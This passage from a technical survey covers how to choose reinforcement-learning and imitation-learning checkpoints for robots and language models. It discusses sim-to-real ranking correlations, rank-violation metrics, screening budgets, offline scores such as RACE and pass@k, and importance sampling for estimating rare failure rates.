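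2. The proof then uses an upper limit on the error of each estimate, which shrinks as the variance shrinks, and concludes that the estimate with the smaller limit has the smaller error. This does not follow. If one person owes at most £50 and another at most £100, the first may still owe more. With a perfect simulator, the plain average of the uneven policy has no error, while the worst-case estimate is wrong by 0.2.
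3. The last step argues that the difference between two worst-case estimates varies less, so it is more likely to have the right sign. Low variance only keeps a quantity close to its own mean, and that mean may have the wrong sign.

The theorem itself fails in the same example. If the simulator is perfect, the uneven policy is better, at 0.9 versus 0.85. The plain average then always ranks the two policies correctly, but the worst-case estimate always ranks them wrongly once *k* exceeds about 0.03. To be correct, the theorem would need an assumption about how the robot differs from the simulator, such as that the robot spends more time in low-reward states.

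Khor and Weng acknowledge that the reweighted distribution is not necessarily closer to the real one. The estimate is still a reasonable heuristic, because a policy that often comes close to failing in simulation may well be affected more by small differences between the simulation and the robot. However, the evidence for the estimate comes from only 18 policies.

### Nine navigation policies and a flaw in the simulator

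In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard method for checking a simulator's rankings of policies. They trained nine navigation policies, with different sensors and simulator settings, to reach a given point in a room. They scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of obstacles, built a copy of it in the simulator Habitat, and tested every policy in both places from the same starting points. The 405 real-world runs, on a small wheeled robot, took about 40 hours.

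They measure agreement by the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between simulated and real scores. With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation for success rate was only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly always in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

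Much of the trouble came from a flaw in the simulator, which let a robot that hit a wall slide along it instead of stopping. The policies had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped whenever its bumper touched something. No robustness measure calculated from the simulated scores alone would have revealed the problem, because sliding worked in every simulated layout.

Kadian and colleagues then looked for better simulator settings by testing 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no noise, the correlations rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. These figures are probably too favorable for the same reason as Khor and Weng's 0.55, because the researchers chose the best setting and reported its results using the same nine policies. The case for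 turning off sliding is stronger because there is a physical reason for it.

Their table of average path scores also shows that a correlation is a poor guide to the final choice of policy. Both versions of the simulator would have selected the policy that did best on the robot, where it scored 0.74. It led the runner-up by only 0.81 to 0.80 under the competition settings, and by 0.70 to 0.64 under the improved settings.

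A simulated benchmark that doesn't match the robot's surroundings can give higher scores to policies that perform worse on the real robot. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares networks that process a robot's camera images. The correlation between simulated and real performance was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations designed to match the real tasks.

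### What a high correlation can hide

Recent studies often report much higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between results from a simulated benchmark and results from 752 real trials of picking up objects. *DREAM* (2026) reports Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for two tasks, but it compared only three policies per task, and a random guess would rank three policies correctly one time in six.

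Such figures are hard to compare because the measures respond to different errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates, which is the normal situation among late checkpoints. Rank correlation measures the order directly but, like the average rank in the example with three checkpoints, ignores the size of the gaps. Many robotics researchers therefore add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

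$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\left(|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}_{ij}\right)$$

*R* is the real success rate, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the simulator ranks policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the MMRV takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy it is misranked against, then averages these differences over all policies.

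In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a simulator built from photographs of real scenes correctly ranked two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the ninth, the policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated trials. Choosing the wrong policy would have lowered the real success rate by only five points, so the MMRV for this pair is only 0.05, even though the second policy's simulated success rate was almost 39 points too high.

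As with the five-episode PPO tests, a mix of weak and strong candidates can also inflate the correlation. For example, a test might include six checkpoints, three early ones that can barely do the task and three late ones that do it well. If a simulator ranks the early ones correctly but reverses the order of the late ones, the rank correlation is still 0.77, even though the checkpoint ranked first is actually the worst of the three late ones. Khor and Weng avoided this by testing only late checkpoints, which makes their low correlations more informative than many higher ones.

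*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes two checks for this problem. The first simulates the correlation that would arise if success depended only on the amount of training, and compares it with the observed correlation. The second recalculates the correlation among policies with the same amount of training. The researchers developed the checks for prediction errors on recorded data, which need no rollouts, but the checks would also work for simulated success rates.

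### Checkpoints tested on real robot arms

Some recent studies follow individual training runs both in simulation and on real robots. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a robot arm to test checkpoints from different stages of training. The tasks were packing a plush toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block. The policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers used scans and videos of the real scene to build a simulator that models how the toy and rope deform.

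The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three tasks. A standard simulator reached only 0.24 for the rope and 0.65 for the block, and its developers' tools could not simulate the toy stably enough to include it. When the researchers left out a step that matches the simulated colours to the robot's cameras, the correlation for the block fell from 0.92 to 0.53.

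The most useful result for choosing checkpoints is that one toy-packing policy's success rate peaked after 5,000 training iterations and dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. Testing in simulation would have kept an engineer from installing the last checkpoint, which was clearly worse. But each checkpoint was tested for only 16 to 27 episodes per task, and the correlations mix checkpoints from all stages of training, so the study is weaker evidence about small differences between good checkpoints.

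In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to improve a large pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from images and verbal instructions. They then tested intermediate checkpoints on the real arm. On two tasks, placing objects in a bowl and opening a drawer, checkpoints that succeeded more often in simulation generally also succeeded more often on the real arm.

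They call the relationship imperfect and use it to justify training until simulated success levels off. An engineer can use this rule to decide when to stop training, but not to choose which checkpoint on the plateau to keep. Khor and Weng begin with that choice.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) compared four checkpoints in simulation and in 250 real runs. The evaluator of the real runs did not know the simulated results, and so could not favour the expected winner when judging doubtful cases. The simulation used 5,000 episodes with varied textures, objects and distracting items, and its results agreed well with the real ones. However, the four checkpoints came from successive versions of the training method, so they probably differed more than neighbouring checkpoints from one training run.

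### Choosing a balancing policy on one set of motions

*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the full procedure. The researchers trained a Unitree G1, the same robot Khor and Weng used, to stand on one leg while copying a reference motion. They tested every checkpoint from a single training run in MuJoCo on 90 validation motions, which varied in how deeply the robot squatted and how high it raised its free foot. Each motion lasted about five seconds, and the robot attempted it ten times with different simulated sensor errors.

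A rollout counted as a success only if the robot stayed close to the reference motion without falling, hopping or putting down its free foot. The researchers chose the checkpoint that balanced best, then reported its results on 90 other motions.

Training reward was practically useless for choosing a checkpoint because it had essentially no correlation with success in the tests. Reward levelled off once the policy could follow the motions, while success varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The chosen checkpoint, saved after 262,000 steps, was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. On the held-out motions, it succeeded in 98.9% of cases with perfect sensors and 61.8% with sensor errors.

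The run produced hundreds of checkpoints. Testing 200 of them on 90 motions, with ten attempts per motion, would take 180,000 rollouts, or about 250 hours of simulated movement. That is feasible on parallel computers but not on one robot.

The sensor errors also changed which policies looked best. Zhou and colleagues retrained the policy several times, each time removing one part of the method and choosing a checkpoint in the same way. Four of these versions had similar success rates with perfect sensors.

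| Part removed | Success with perfect sensors | Success with sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for fast ankle commands | 86.7% | 47.7% |
| Penalty for fast knee commands | 85.6% | 44.0% |
| Penalty for leaning too near the edge of the foot | 83.3% | 51.0% |
| Penalty for jerky commands | 82.2% | 48.1% |

The two versions that ranked highest with perfect sensors ranked lowest with sensor errors. Chance could explain this reversal, because the differences are small and, with 90 motions, the standard error in the middle column is about four points. The reversal still shows why the team selected checkpoints under the noisy conditions it expected on the robot.

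Using held-out motions keeps a lucky selection from inflating the reported score, but it tests only a limited kind of generalisation. The held-out motions come from the same collection and the same nine classes of pose as the validation motions, and the sensor errors follow the same model. Testing on a different floor or with a heavier robot would reveal more about robustness. All the main results come from the selected checkpoint, so it isn't clear how much better it was than the last checkpoint.

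Zhou and colleagues installed the chosen checkpoint on a real G1, which kept its balance through various motions. They call this evidence qualitative because they did not measure a success rate on the robot. The demonstration confirms that the selected policy works, but not that it works better than neighbouring checkpoints, because they did not run the same test on any other checkpoint from the run.

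*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compared policies on the four-legged robot ANYmal-D by having each one cross a step 100 times and counting how often the robot's lower legs hit it. The paper measured these contacts because policies that complete the same task in simulation can interact with the terrain very differently. It used the final checkpoint of each run and made no selection on the robot, which is a fair way to compare training methods. A direct test of whether selecting checkpoints in simulation helps on the robot would give 100 attempts each to the last checkpoint, the one with the highest reward and the one with the best simulated scores.

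## Choosing language-model and robot checkpoints with few or no rollouts

Filling in a full results matrix is practical in a fast simulator, but not when each rollout takes a minute on a robot arm or requires a long answer from a language model. With 50 checkpoints, 20 environment variations and 30 rollouts per cell, an engineer needs 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 rollouts. At one minute each, they would take 500 hours on one robot.

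### Screening in two stages

The engineer can avoid most of this work by testing all the checkpoints briefly and only the best few thoroughly. Running five rollouts per cell across the whole matrix takes 5,000 rollouts. Running 30 fresh rollouts per cell for the top five checkpoints takes another 3,000. The total of 8,000 is 73% less than the full test.

The first stage may eliminate the best checkpoint. Suppose the best one succeeds in 80% of rollouts, ten others succeed in 76%, and the rest do much worse. Each first-stage mean comes from 100 rollouts, so its standard error is about four points, as large as the gap. The best checkpoint will then miss the top five about one time in five. When that happens, the selected checkpoint's success rate is only four points lower. Keeping ten checkpoints instead of five reduces the risk to about 1% but requires another 3,000 rollouts.

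Screening is much less reliable if the selection rule uses the worst score, because that score comes from a single cell with five rollouts. A checkpoint that succeeds 80% of the time in all 20 variations has about a 70% chance of succeeding at most twice out of five in at least one of them, which makes it look brittle when it isn't. Screening by the mean and applying the worst-score rule later can discard the checkpoint that the rule would have chosen. In the earlier example with three walking checkpoints, B had the highest worst score but the lowest mean, so screening by the mean would have eliminated it first.

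The engineer could also test fewer variations, as the RPOSST method does for racing, or run no new rollouts and score checkpoints from existing data.

### Hard questions in the training log

A language model is a policy whose actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, score language-model checkpoints using only the rewards and probabilities that the training program already records. They trained three small models on maths problems with GRPO, a relative of PPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Each run had 1,000 steps, with eight questions per step and eight answers per question, and produced ten checkpoints.

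The score of a checkpoint takes four steps to calculate.

1. Collect the questions from the 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. Calculate how uncertain the model was about its answers to each question.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent of the questions.
4. Average the rewards for all the answers to those questions.

The uncertainty of an answer *a* with *T* tokens to a question *s* is its average negative log-likelihood:

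$$u(a)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},s)$$

The uncertainty is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. Dividing by *T* keeps an answer's length from inflating its uncertainty. The researchers reason that most checkpoints can solve the easy questions, so the hard ones separate good checkpoints from mediocre ones.

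They compared this rule with four others: the highest mean training reward, the highest reward on a separate validation set, the last checkpoint, and a rule that averages only the highest few per cent of training rewards. They tested the chosen checkpoints on four maths benchmarks. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and four benchmarks, with one column for each set of training problems.

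| Selection rule | GSM8K | DeepScaleR | GSM-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 18.0% | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| Validation reward | 18.4% | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 18.5% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| Highest training rewards | 18.5% | 19.0% | 18.4% |
| Uncertainty-guided | 19.2% | 20.8% | 19.6% |

The uncertainty-guided rule has the highest average in every column, and Nguyen and colleagues count it as best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, benchmark and training set. But much of its lead comes from AMC 2023, a school competition with only about 50 problems. Without that benchmark, its lead over the next-best rule falls to 0.3, 1.0 and 0.3 points, which are small differences given three runs per combination.

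The researchers also tuned the share of questions to keep separately for each model and training set, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500. MATH-500 is one of the four test benchmarks, so these results required some extra testing. Where such testing isn't possible, the researchers suggest keeping 3% for weak models and 10% for strong ones.

At 3%, the score depends on 24 questions. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and a fifth of the answers are correct, the standard error is between about 3 and 8 points, depending on how often the eight answers to a question agree. The questions also differ between checkpoints, and the answers come from the policies of the preceding 100 steps, as in the training-data rule for PPO. A ten-step window gave similar results overall and would reduce this mixing of policies, but it leaves fewer questions.

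A more serious problem for finding brittle behaviour is that the rule leaves out questions the model gets confidently wrong, because its answers to them have low uncertainty.

### Why a small average error can mislead

Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. Engineers often judge them by showing them camera images from demonstrations held out of training and measuring how far their actions differ from the demonstrator's. *RACE* describes two weaknesses of averaging these errors and proposes a score, also named RACE, that corrects for both. All the policies in the study learned by imitation.

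Suppose a recording of a robot moving a cup has ten time steps. Policy A matches the recording exactly at nine steps but is 3 cm off at the other and knocks the cup over. Policy B is 1 cm off at every step and puts the cup down safely. The mean squared error is 0.9 cm² for A and 1.0 cm² for B, so selecting the policy with the lower error would pick A, even though only B succeeds.

The other weakness is that the recording continues as if A had made no mistake, so A's score still counts accurate predictions in scenes it would never have reached.

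In the case of a single type of movement, RACE is calculated as follows:

$$w_t=\exp\left(-\max\left\{\frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1,\,0\right\}\right),\qquad C_t=w_1w_2\cdots w_t,\qquad S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t$$

Here δ is the policy's deviation from the recorded action, and η is the largest deviation that is not penalized. To set η, the method finds similar moments in the recordings and measures how much the recorded actions differ there. η is therefore small where the demonstrators did nearly the same thing, such as when fitting a lid, and large where their movements varied more. The method calculates a separate *w* for each type of movement, such as translation and rotation, and combines them so that the lowest counts most.

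If the limit is 1.5 cm throughout, B's score is 1. A's mistake has a *w* of 0.37, which lowers *C* from that moment on. A scores 0.49 if the mistake comes at the third moment and 0.87 if it comes at the ninth, although the cup falls over in both cases. The score therefore reflects how far the policy gets before a serious mistake more than how often it succeeds.

A small experiment supports the idea. The researchers added either slight noise throughout the task or stronger noise only at critical moments, such as aligning a lid with a box, to one simulated policy. Mean squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. Slight noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and RACE by 1.4%, while noise at critical moments lowered the success rate by 40 points and RACE by 52.7%.

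### How well RACE finds the best checkpoint

The main test used eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. The success rates used for comparison came from 200 rollouts per checkpoint, while each score used only ten successful recordings. In the table, validation loss is the training objective computed on held-out recordings, and the off-manifold norm measures how far an action lies from any combination of expert actions in similar situations.

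| Score | Best checkpoint ranked first | Best checkpoint in top five | Rank correlation | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 95% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Validation loss | 31% | 75% | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Mean squared error | 0% | 20% | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| Off-manifold norm | 25% | 72% | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Normalised regret is the difference in success rate between the best checkpoint and the top-ranked one, divided by the difference between the best and worst checkpoints. Five checkpoints picked at random from 12 would include the best one 42% of the time, so choosing by mean squared error did worse than chance.

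The average rank correlation for validation loss obscures large differences between tasks. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.97 on six tasks, but −0.40 for making coffee and −0.89 for sorting cans. RACE's correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across the eight tasks, though validation loss beat it on some, such as clearing objects into a drawer (0.97 to 0.64). Validation loss often ranks checkpoints very well, but an engineer with a new task can't tell in advance whether it will rank them correctly or almost in reverse.

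The researchers computed the scores in the table using demonstrations like those in the training data. When they instead used successful rollouts from another policy with added noise, RACE's correlation fell only to 0.78, but validation loss's correlation fell to −0.47.

These results make RACE look somewhat better than it is because its settings were different for each task. With one set of settings for all tasks, its average correlation over the three kinds of recordings was 0.69 instead of 0.80. The lower figure is the better guide for an engineer who has no success rates to tune against. Including checkpoints from all stages of training also inflates the correlations.

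On a real robot arm, the researchers ran 1,800 rollouts, 30 for each of ten checkpoints on six tasks. Three tasks used a fairly small policy, and validation loss tended to rank its checkpoints in the reverse of their true order. The other three used π0.5, a large pre-trained model, and the simpler scores ranked its checkpoints moderately well. RACE's ranking agreed with real success rates in both groups and was the best of the four methods overall.

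For one task, moving an apple into a bowl, RACE had a rank correlation of 0.83 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.23. Despite the high correlation, the gap in real success rate for each checkpoint's worst misranking averaged 23 percentage points. Adding successful rollouts of the final policy to the recordings reduced this average gap to 7 points.

### Success on the first attempt or eventually

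Validation loss also fails to show whether a policy is improving everywhere or only where it already works. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, study this using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts from the same starting position succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_c\left[1-(1-q_c)^k\right]$$

Here *q* is the success rate from starting position *c*, and the average is over starting positions. With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary mean success rate.

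For example, policy A may succeed 50% of the time from each of two starting positions, while policy B succeeds 100% of the time from the first position and 10% from the second. Policy B has the higher mean success rate, 55% to 50%. But with ten attempts per position, policy A succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time and policy B only 83%, averaged over the two positions.

Sun and colleagues found that imitation training tends to make policies more reliable from easy starting positions while removing their occasional successes from hard ones. Mean success kept rising or levelled off late in training, while pass@*k* for large *k* peaked earlier and then fell. The researchers connect this to overfitting because, late in training, two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations produced increasingly different actions in new situations.

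The difference matters if the policy will be trained further. In one experiment, the researchers collected the same number of rollouts from an earlier and a final checkpoint, added the successful ones to the demonstrations and trained new policies. In a threading task, the new policy's mean success rate was 37.1% with rollouts from the earlier checkpoint and 32.1% with rollouts from the final one. The earlier checkpoint was also the better starting point for reinforcement learning, although the two checkpoints had similar mean success rates before that training.

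To find such a checkpoint without rollouts, Sun and colleagues have each policy generate many actions for every recorded situation. They then look at the whole distribution of errors instead of the average. Small errors among the best actions show that the policy can still produce a good one, and small errors among the worst show that it does so consistently. They rescale both measures, score each checkpoint by the worse of the two, and choose the checkpoint with the best score.

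On a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, this rule picked the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200, which beat the final checkpoint by 10 percentage points in mean success and 20 points in pass@5. The test used five rollouts from each of 20 starting positions, so the difference in mean success could easily be luck, and the difference in pass@5 amounts to four starting positions.

### Benchmarks as environment variations

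For a language model, each benchmark can serve as a row of the results matrix. An engineer with a limited budget will usually learn more by adding new tasks than by repeating the same ones many times. In *Credit Where It Matters*, a model working in a computer terminal got the same result in all four attempts on 61% of 1,376 tasks.

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read records of what other AI agents did and label them safe or unsafe. It learned first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The table compares the checkpoints after each stage on six benchmarks, using F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The last column gives the score for flagging every record.

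| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 97.71 | 99.40 | 66.67 |
| R-Judge | 77.61 | 82.17 | 72.22 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.20 | 62.79 | 79.08 |
| ASSEBench | 82.81 | 88.11 | 70.64 |
| HINTBench | 94.10 | 97.23 | 90.25 |
| AgentHazard | 97.25 | 99.20 | 100.00 |
| Mean | 86.95 | 88.15 | 79.81 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores on five benchmarks but lowered the score on OpenAgentSafety by more than nine points. The later checkpoint has the higher mean, while the earlier one has the higher worst score and the lower maximum regret (5.3 versus 9.4). If cases like those in the other five benchmarks are equally common, the earlier checkpoint has the higher weighted mean once cases like those in OpenAgentSafety make up more than about 26% of the work. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the better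 checkpoint can depend on where it will be used.

The last column makes that choice less clear. On OpenAgentSafety, both checkpoints score lower than a model that flags everything, because 189 of the 289 records are unsafe and F1 doesn't count safe records that are correctly recognised. An operator should therefore compare missed dangers and false alarms separately before preferring the earlier checkpoint. AgentHazard contains no safe records, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

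How benchmarks are combined can also change which training method appears best. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which the model finishes a partial maths solution in several ways and the results are compared. It tests four rules for where to split the solution: at the midpoint, where the wording is most uncertain, where the model's answer changes most when a prompt asks for it early, and where internal signals of the answer change most. The paper tests each run every 20 steps. Its main results use the checkpoint with the highest mean over three benchmarks, one of the three selection rules it reports.

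The table shows these results for Nemotron-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. The last column weights each benchmark by its number of problems.

| Where to split | OlympiadBench (674 problems) | AIME 2026 (30) | Omni-MATH-500 (500) | Equal weights | Weighted by problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 43.3 | 47.1 | 32.2 | 40.9 | 38.8 |
| Uncertain wording | 43.8 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
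| Prompted answer | 44.3 | 55.6 | 35.4 | 45.1 | 40.9 |
| Internal signals | 44.8 | 53.8 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 41.7 |

When the benchmarks are weighted equally, the last two methods tie and the midpoint beats uncertain wording. Weighting each benchmark by its number of problems breaks the tie and puts uncertain wording ahead of the midpoint. The equal-weight mean gives each AIME problem more than 20 times the influence of an OlympiadBench problem. Different weights might also have picked different checkpoints from each run, which could change the order again. The two new methods beat the older ones under both weightings, so that result is more trustworthy than the exact ranking.

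### Using a cheap score to make a shortlist

RACE's simulated results suggest using it to shortlist checkpoints and then using rollouts to choose among them. The best checkpoint ranked first in fewer than half the runs, but it was in the top five in 95% of them. With 12 checkpoints, 20 variations and 30 rollouts of each checkpoint in each variation, testing only those five would take 3,000 rollouts instead of 7,200. The evidence for shortlisting with the uncertainty-guided rule is weaker, because Nguyen and colleagues report only the checkpoint it ranks first, not how often the best one ranks just below that.

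An easily computed score can replace rollouts when choosing a slightly worse checkpoint does little harm and the policy will work under the conditions in which the data were recorded. For example, an engineer choosing a checkpoint for another round of training can correct a poor choice later. It also helps if rollouts on a similar earlier run have confirmed that the score ranks checkpoints correctly, because a plausible score, such as validation loss, can fail badly on a new task.

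The score can't replace rollouts when the engineer wants to know how a policy copes with changed conditions. Demonstrations recorded on a dry floor don't show how the robot recovers from a slip. The engineer could record successful runs in every variation, such as ten in each of 20 variations, and use the same 200 recordings to score every checkpoint, but none of these studies tested that. Even then, the score couldn't predict what a policy does after its own mistakes take it into situations that no recording contains, a limit that *RACE* acknowledges.

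With reinforcement learning, a policy may find a good solution that no demonstrator used. RACE would penalize the policy for every large deviation, and the study included no such policies. RACE also ranks checkpoints without estimating their success rates, so the engineer still needs rollouts to find out whether the top-ranked checkpoint is good enough to deploy.

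## Finding rare failures in simulated driving and humanoid control

An engineer may miss rare failures even after running many rollouts. A driving policy that leaves the road once in 10,000 episodes will usually look perfect in a test of a few hundred episodes, and so will one that fails ten times as often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a method for finding the situations in which a trained agent fails and estimating how often it fails overall.

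### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance that *n* episodes contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

With *p* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 97%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the engineer has to reduce that to 5%, which requires a *pn* of about 3, or about 30,000 episodes.

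By the same calculation, if *n* random episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a policy that failed more often would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of *n* episodes. After 300 episodes without a failure, the bound is 1%, a hundred times the true rate in the example.

The bound holds for a policy that the engineer chose before the test. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a failure rate of 3/*n*, and each goes through *n* episodes. Two or three will have a clean record by luck, and an engineer who picks one of those has not found a safer policy. The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test, just as it does when the engineer selects by average return.

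Short tests also leave most good checkpoints tied. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests, compared with 97% for one that fails once in 10,000. With 3,000 tests each, the chances fall to 5% and 74%. That separates the two policies fairly well, but testing 50 checkpoints this way takes 150,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues found that for some agents, random testing was inadequate even when it used as much computation as training.

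### Learning from weaker agents

A better approach is to test mainly in conditions where the policy is likely to fail. But a nearly perfect policy produces too few failures to learn these conditions from. Uesato and colleagues therefore learn them from related agents that fail more often, including earlier agents from the same training run.

1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes of the weaker agents' episodes. Much of this data already exists in the training log.
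2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.
3. Choose new starting conditions, favouring those with a high predicted risk.
4. Run the final policy in the chosen conditions and record its failures.
5. To estimate the overall failure rate, give each failure a weight that corrects for how much the test favoured its starting condition.

An engineer who only wants to find failures can skip the last step and run the policy in the riskiest of many random candidates. Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because the share of failures in such a test is a poor guide to how often the policy fails in ordinary use.

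### The importance-sampling formula

The correction in the last step is called importance sampling. Write *d*(*x*) for the probability of starting condition *x* in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the test. The outcome *c* of each test is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

To see why this is unbiased, write *f*(*x*) for the policy's chance of failing from condition *x*. The average of the estimate over all possible tests is

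$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x d(x)\,f(x)=p$$

The *q* cancels as long as it is above zero wherever the policy can fail. The predicted risk changes only how often each condition is tested, so a poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Suppose a humanoid starts with a strong tilt in 1% of episodes and falls in 1% of those, but never falls otherwise. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 random episodes, about ten would have tilted starts and probably none would end in a fall. If half the test episodes have tilted starts instead, about five will end in a fall. Each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 50,000 episodes to be as precise.

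The variance of the estimate is smallest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *d*(*x*) multiplied by the square root of *f*(*x*). If two conditions have equal *d*(*x*), one in which the policy always fails should therefore be tested ten times as often as one in which it fails 1% of the time, not a hundred times as often, as it would be if testing were proportional to the failure probability.

### Results and the choice among 50 checkpoints

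Uesato and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and humanoid control. It found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, taking minutes to hours instead of days.

They also used it to choose among 50 checkpoints. Robustness changed unevenly over training, so the latest checkpoint may not be the safest, even if average performance has levelled off.

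Importance sampling works well for choosing among checkpoints because the weights depend on the starting conditions, not the policy, so the engineer can draw one set of conditions and run every checkpoint in it. In the humanoid example, testing 50 checkpoints in 1,000 conditions takes 50,000 episodes, while random testing with the same precision would take 2.5 million. The conditions should not come from a search for one checkpoint's failures, for the same reason that reusable test suites draw on several policies.

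### Whether later policies fail where earlier ones did

The method saves time only if the final policy tends to fail where weaker agents did. This is plausible if training gradually shrinks the set of difficult conditions, but less plausible if training replaces one way of moving with another that has different weaknesses.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took conditions from the training logs of three simulated agents and ran the final version of each agent in them again. One agent parks a car, another keeps a humanoid upright for 300 steps, and the third drives along a winding road using camera images. The following percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's counts and rounded failure rates.

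| Task | Conditions run again | Final agent's failure rate after an earlier failure | Final agent's failure rate after an earlier pass | Share of its failures that followed an earlier pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Road driving | 5,162 | 62% | 6% | 44% |

The assumption is useful. The final humanoid and driving agents were about ten times as likely to fail in conditions where an earlier agent had failed as in other conditions, and the ratio was much larger for parking. But more than half of the final humanoid's failures occurred in conditions that an earlier agent had passed, so testing the final policy only on the old failures would have missed them.

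Some of these changes are due to luck, since Xu and colleagues ran the final agent only once in each condition and the outcome can vary between runs. The final agents still failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of the conditions, so the table gives only indirect evidence about policies that fail once in 10,000 episodes. Almost all of such a policy's early failures have disappeared, and the few failures it still has could be left over from early training or new.

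A failure predictor can generalise from the conditions it has seen to similar ones. It can therefore find some new failures, but only those that resemble old ones.

### When the new failure lies elsewhere

Suppose late training has introduced a second weakness in the humanoid robot. An occasional misstep now also makes it fall in about one of every 9,900 episodes that start upright, which doubles its true failure rate to 2 in 10,000.

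The test still uses 500 tilted and 500 upright starts. The upright starts have only about a 5% chance of including a fall, so the engineer will usually see just the familiar failures and estimate 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If an upright start does end in a fall, that fall gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the estimate jumps to about 21 in 10,000. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a single test gives either half the true rate or about ten times it. The low estimate looks more precise, because all the failures in it have the same small weight.

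The engineer can apply the 3/*n* rule to the upright starts alone. After 500 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound for those starts is 0.6%, about 60 times the estimated overall rate. So the importance-sampling estimate may be a good measure of the known weakness, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe elsewhere. Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 upright starts without a failure.

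If the test never uses upright starts, the estimate stays too low however many episodes the engineer runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 paper on rare errors in language models, addresses this with defensive sampling, which mixes some draws from the ordinary distribution into the failure-seeking one. If a fraction λ of the draws comes from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ. This limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make rare, unexpected failures more likely to appear.

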